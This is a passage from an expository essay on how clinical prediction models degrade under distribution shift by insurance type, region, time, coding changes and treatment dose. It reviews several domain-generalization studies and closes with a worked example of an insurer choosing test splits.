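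An insurance split resembles some real datasets. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) used a database of commercial insurance claims with almost 1.2 million coronary artery disease patients. A model built on commercial claims presumably learns very little about people whose only insurance is Medicaid.

Researchers could also test cases between total exclusion and a normal mixture by training models on the same total number of patients, with Medicare shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and testing them all on the same Medicare patients. The 2021 study of COPD models varied the share of low-status patients in this way but stopped at 12.5%. In TableShift's length-of-stay task, a 5% share would be about 430 of the 8,634 training patients. If that many were enough to remove most of the gap, the result for total exclusion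 would matter little to any hospital with a few hundred Medicare records.

### The categories change while the data accumulate

Massachusetts passed a health reform in April 2006, about halfway through the period MIMIC-III covers. The law extended Medicaid, created subsidised plans for other people on low incomes and, from July 2007, required most adults to have insurance. So some Boston patients who would have paid for their own care in 2005 had coverage by 2008. The hospital could have recorded the new subsidised plans as Medicaid, private insurance or "government", and its choice would affect which patients were in each of those groups.

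MIMIC-III's public files make it hard to compare patients from before and after the reform. Each patient's dates were shifted by a random amount to protect privacy, so the real year of an admission is unknown. A MIMIC-III experiment that holds out Medicaid patients therefore mixes people who qualified under different rules and can't be separated.

Medicaid is also about to change nationally. As passed in July 2025, the federal budget law requires many adults in states that expanded Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. States must start by January 2027 unless they get extra time. People with serious health problems, among others, are exempt. The law also requires states to recheck the eligibility of adults in the expansion group every six months. If healthier adults lose coverage more often than sick ones, the average Medicaid patient will become sicker even if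 no one's health changes. Testing a model on a hospital's 2024 Medicaid patients would then be a less reliable guide to how it performs on the hospital's Medicaid patients in 2028.

A held-out test is still valid for the group as it was when the data were collected, so one partial solution is to report the years and eligibility rules with the result. Another is to define groups by a more stable measure. A poverty-income ratio of 1.3 meant roughly the same in 2001 as in 2017, and an age of 70 meant exactly the same. Researchers who know the real dates can also treat the rule change itself as a shift, by training on Medicaid patients from before the change and testing on Medicaid patients from after it.

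### Some splits are in a benchmark because accuracy drops

For each dataset in TableShift, Gardner and colleagues searched until they had a split that was realistic and produced a gap in accuracy. They kept a known realistic split if accuracy fell by at least one point, and otherwise took the split with the largest gap. In the food stamps task, for example, they thought that any region of the United States could equally well have been held out.

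In an invented example, dataset A has five groups, and holding out each in turn gives shift gaps of +1, 0, −1, −2 and −6 points. Dataset B's gaps are +2, +1, 0, 0 and −0.5. Under the largest-gap rule and the one-point minimum, the benchmark keeps only the task with the −6 gap. Across all ten splits, the average gap is −0.55 points, and only four splits show any drop. Someone who reads only the benchmark would overestimate how often accuracy falls and by how much.

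Chance makes the bias worse when test sets are small. Suppose five groups all have a true gap of zero, and each measured gap has a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the length-of-stay task. The worst measured gap would average about −1.7 points and would pass the one-point minimum roughly three times out of four. The benchmark's main table shows some signs of this selection. The two smallest gaps, for income and unemployment, are −1.25 and −1.28 points, just past the minimum. The criteria also require a statistically significant gap, but the gap for voting is −2.58 points with a standard error of 1.6, so its approximate 95% interval, −5.7 to +0.6, includes zero.

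The same practice occurs in purely clinical research. In *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, Wu, Yao and colleagues held out the Midwest from the eICU database because it had shown the largest performance gap in a pilot study. Their ordinary model predicted readmission there with an AUC of 0.510, hardly better than guessing. Singh and colleagues tested eICU regions against one another without choosing the worst and found a median shift gap of −0.001 for death in hospital. The two papers give very different impressions of how much regions matter, but their outcomes and models also differ, so selection is not the only possible explanation.

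Benchmark designers still have a good reason to select groupings that show a performance gap, because without a gap the benchmark can't distinguish a robust method from an ordinary one. The comparison of training methods on eICU patients from the South, described earlier, had this problem. Researchers can address the bias from selecting for gaps by publishing the whole search, including the groups that showed no drop. They can also choose the split with one half of the data and measure the gap on the other half, which removes the part of the bias that comes from chance.

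### Insurance, region and time in the same studies

Two teams have tested more than one kind of shift and also trained a comparison model, often called an oracle, on data from the held-out group. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, trained models on MIMIC-III patients with Medicare or Medicaid and tested them on privately insured patients, the reverse of TableShift's direction. In MIMIC-IV they tested on patients admitted after 2017. Wu's team held out the Midwest in eICU and patients admitted after 2014 in MIMIC-IV. The table shows the AUCs:

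| Study and held-out group | Outcome | Trained on the other groups | Trained on the held-out group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, private insurance | Death | 0.550 | 0.706 | 0.156 |
| Hu, private insurance | Readmission | 0.622 | 0.697 | 0.076 |
| Hu, later years | Death | 0.591 | 0.689 | 0.098 |
| Hu, later years | Readmission | 0.606 | 0.685 | 0.079 |
| Wu, Midwest | Death | 0.803 | 0.839 | 0.036 |
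| Wu, Midwest | Readmission | 0.510 | 0.677 | 0.167 |
| Wu, later years | Death | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.037 |
| Wu, later years | Readmission | 0.665 | 0.693 | 0.028 |

In Hu's study, the change in insurance type reduced performance more than the change in years did for predicting death, and about as much for predicting readmission. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different databases, one with 6,497 patients and the other with 49,558. The insurance figures may also be too large, because the oracle may have trained on some of the patients it was tested on. Hu and colleagues write that no model except the oracle had seen the test set, which suggests this overlap.

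A study's design seems to matter as much as the kind of shift. Both teams predicted readmission in later years of MIMIC-IV, but one found a difference of 0.079 and the other 0.028. Hu's team kept only patients with at least two visits and used a different cut-off year. I would not rank insurance, region and time from these eight numbers, but they support the weaker conclusion that a change of insurance is not obviously more harmful than the passage of a few years.

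Changes over time can also hurt a model suddenly. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict heart failure and stroke with data up to the end of 2013, then followed its AUC month by month. The AUC declined gradually, then fell quickly between October and December 2015. In October 2015 the United States replaced its ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10, a list about five times as long. Lee's team had translated the old codes into new ones, but 27% of the diagnosis codes have no simple match and 3% have no match at all. Some codes became about twice as common after the change. A different base rate is unlikely to explain the drop, because the team paired each patient who developed the disease with a similar one who didn't.

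Splitting by insurance or hospital within a single year could not have revealed this problem, because every group switched codes at once. MIMIC-IV can't show it clearly, because the public files give only a three-year band for each admission, such as 2014 to 2016. The test years in Wu's later-years test include the switch, so part of the drop may come from the new codes.

### Changes in treatment

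In intensive care, a world model predicts how a patient's vital signs will respond to a given course of treatment. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of shift in this setting. It divided patients by age, type of disease, era, dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and dose of sedatives, but not by insurance.

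For each kind of shift, the researchers cut the patients into groups, trained a model on one group and tested it on each of the others. They then averaged the results over all the pairs, so nobody had to pick a held-out group. For the two drugs, they compared the quarter of treated patients with the lowest doses and the quarter with the highest. The table gives the typical error across nine vital signs in MIMIC-IV, where lower is better:

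| Method | In-distribution | Age | Disease | Era | Vasopressor dose | Sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last measurement | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| PatchTST | 8.93 | 9.68 | 9.18 | 8.92 | 12.15 | 11.60 |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.72 | 9.30 | 9.05 | 10.45 | 10.28 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

PatchTST, a general forecasting network, lost no accuracy when the era changed and a moderate amount when age changed. When the doses changed, it was less accurate than a rule that repeats the last measurement. That rule had almost the same error in every column, so the patients in the dose tests were not much harder to predict.

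The likely reason is that doctors give more of a vasopressor when a patient's blood pressure is falling. A model can therefore learn to treat a high dose as a sign of low blood pressure, even though the drug raises it. When the researchers set the doses to zero, PatchTST's predictions moved in the pharmacologically expected direction only 36% of the time. Their own model, PhysioWorld, which has the direction of each drug's effect built in, reached 86%.

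Xu and colleagues say that every purely data-driven model did worse under a change of dose than under any change of patients. A method that reweights patients by their probability of treatment may be an exception, because its error was 10.55 under changes of both disease and vasopressor dose. The general pattern is still clear, though it may not extend to predictions of death, particularly from models that don't use treatments as inputs. It is a reason to ask how a new hospital doses its patients before asking how they are insured.

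### Each patient as an environment

All the splits so far depend on a recorded label. Some researchers instead infer the environments from the patients' data, either because no label exists or because a label like "Midwest" is too broad to be useful.

Yang, Westover and Sun (2023), in *Many-domain Generalization for Healthcare Applications*, treat every patient as a separate environment. Their method, ManyDG, is meant to remove what is specific to one patient's records, such as noise from a particular recording device, and keep what indicates the outcome.

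It trains on pairs of records from the same patient. A network turns the first record into a list of numbers, z, and then tries to reconstruct the features of the second record from z and the second record's correct label. Since the label is already available, z is useful only if it contains what the two records share because they come from the same person. The method then subtracts the part of each record's features, v, that points in the same direction as z:

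remaining features = v − (v·z ÷ z·z) × z

If v is (3, 4) and z is (1, 0), the part of v along z is (3, 0), and the model predicts from the remaining (0, 4).

On MIMIC-III, ManyDG predicted which drugs a patient would receive. Its score was the number of drugs on both the predicted and actual lists divided by the number on at least one of them. ManyDG scored 0.518, the best rival 0.499 and ordinary training 0.486. For predicting readmission in eICU, ManyDG's AUPRC was 0.726, compared with 0.717 for the best rival.

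These gains were measured on random splits, with 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They are evidence that ManyDG predicts somewhat better for patients similar to those in the training data, but not that it works at a new hospital or for a new type of insurance. The method also needs at least two records per patient, so it couldn't run on TableShift's intensive care tables, which have one stay per person.

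### Clusters of similar patients

Wu's team looks for a smaller number of hidden groups. Their example is fever, which is a normal response to a viral infection but can be a bad sign in someone with heart disease. A single model might not distinguish the two cases, so their method, SLDG, finds groups of patients and trains a small classifier for each.

SLDG clusters patients separately by each type of information, such as diagnoses, treatments and medications. With four types and five clusters in each, it needs 20 clusters, whereas using every combination would need 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). It sets the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when patients are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It updates the clusters every 20 rounds of training. For a new patient, it averages the classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the clusters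 that the patient most resembles.

Unlike ManyDG, SLDG was tested on real shifts. In the Midwest, its AUC for readmission was 0.623, compared with 0.578 for the best competing method and 0.677 for the oracle. For predicting death, its gain over the best competing method was only 0.006. The readmission AUC fell to 0.553 when ordinary k-means replaced SLDG's own clustering procedure, so the results depend heavily on how the clusters are made.

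### Groups cut from a list of diseases

Hu and colleagues argue that clusters like these are too sensitive to the training data, and that one environment per patient is too fine a division to train on reliably. Their method, UdonCare, takes its groups from the ICD-9 disease classification, which is a tree: individual codes sit under broader diseases, and those under whole organ systems. The method has to decide how far down the tree to cut. It gives each branch a score:

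score = exp(purity) + α × coverage × depth

Purity is how similar the codes within the branch are, coverage is the share of all codes that the branch contains, depth is how far down the tree it lies, and α is a constant. The method merges a branch's sub-branches into one group if the branch scores higher than all of them, and keeps them separate if it scores lower than all of them. Otherwise, it tries both options and keeps the one that gives better-separated groups.

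Among heart conditions, UdonCare combined the 15 types of heart failure into one group. It placed essential hypertension in a broader group of hypertensive diseases, but kept several types of acute rheumatic fever separate. A patient can belong to several groups. UdonCare then removes the group's direction from the patient's features, as ManyDG does.

In the insurance test on MIMIC-III, UdonCare predicted death with an AUC of 0.688, compared with 0.663 for ManyDG, 0.550 for ordinary training and 0.706 for the oracle. DANN reached 0.633, although it was one of the methods that did poorly in TableShift. This is the most favourable result for such methods on an insurance split, but ordinary training did so little better than guessing that almost any change might have improved it, and the comparison includes no tree model. Hu's team also took their validation patients from the privately insured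 group. If they used those patients to choose settings, the test was easier than one in which nothing is known about the new group.

### Inferred groups may match no real change

Patients with heart failure and patients with viral infections form clearly different groups, but a hospital may admit both in the same proportions next year as it did this year. A high silhouette score shows that groups are distinct, but not that their proportions or outcomes will change. A new set of diagnosis codes would affect all the groups, and a new dosing policy could affect some patients in several of them. Wu and colleagues judge their clusters by how well separated they are because, as they acknowledge, the true hidden groups are unavailable.

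Disease groups raise a further concern because a disease is often a cause of the outcome. Removing the direction associated with heart failure from a patient's features could discard some of the best evidence that the patient will die. UdonCare's scores suggest that it keeps enough of this information, at least in these tests.

The methods' rankings also differ between studies. SLDG did better than ManyDG at predicting death in Wu's study but did worse in both of Hu's mortality tests. In each of the three papers, the new method came first on nearly every measure.

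Inferred groups are easier to justify when researchers use them only for training. Wu's and Hu's teams trained their methods with inferred groups but tested them using region, year and insurance, which correspond to something outside the dataset. Inferred groups can also identify patients whom no recorded label would pick out. For a test of deployment, a recorded label is usually the better choice, because someone can say in advance whether it will change.

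### Choosing environments for one deployment

Suppose an insurer that covers people through their employers has a model that predicts heart failure within a year. The insurer plans to open a Medicare plan in the same region and use the model there.

The insurer should first list the changes it expects. The new members will mostly be over 65, with more chronic illnesses and a higher rate of heart failure. Their diagnoses may be recorded more fully, because Medicare pays private plans more for members with more recorded illnesses. The local hospitals and the coding system will probably stay the same.

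Grouping by insurance type captures nearly all of these changes, so it is the right choice. Holding out a region or a hospital would test a change that the insurer doesn't expect. The insurer will need claims from an existing Medicare plan, ideally one that serves the same area. If it can't get them, it could train on members under 55 and test on those aged 60 to 64, but this would test only part of the effect of age and none of the other changes.

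Next, the insurer should fix the split before anyone sees a result. It might train on commercial members from 2023 and test on 40,000 commercial and 10,000 Medicare members from 2024, so that both test groups come from the same year. Anyone who moved from one plan to the other should appear in only one set. If 2% of the commercial members and 8% of the Medicare members develop heart failure, each test group has about 800 cases, enough for a standard error of about 0.01 in each AUC. The insurer should also train a comparison model on an equal number of other Medicare members and decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, it could agree to retrain if the comparison model's AUC is at least 0.02 higher.

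The report should then give the base rates beside the performance figures (all invented):

| | Commercial members | Medicare members |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 8% |
| Majority-class accuracy | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| Model's accuracy | 98.1% | 92.3% |
| Model's AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Comparison model's AUC | not tested | 0.77 |
| Average predicted risk | 2% | 5% |

Accuracy falls by 5.8 points, but majority-class accuracy falls by 6 points, so the drop in accuracy is almost no guide to whether the model got worse. The AUC is more useful. The comparison model's AUC is 0.03 higher on the Medicare members, so the insurer should retrain, as it agreed to do. Even after retraining, the AUC would probably stay below 0.80, because heart failure seems harder to predict in this group. The predicted risks are also too low, averaging 5% when 8% of members develop the disease, and the insurer would have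 to correct them before using them to decide who gets extra care.

If the insurer also tried holding out regions, age bands and disease groups, it should report those results, including any that showed no drop. After the launch, it should check the AUC and the average predicted risk every month, because a new set of codes would affect both commercial and Medicare members, and the insurer could not detect that effect by splitting the 2024 data.
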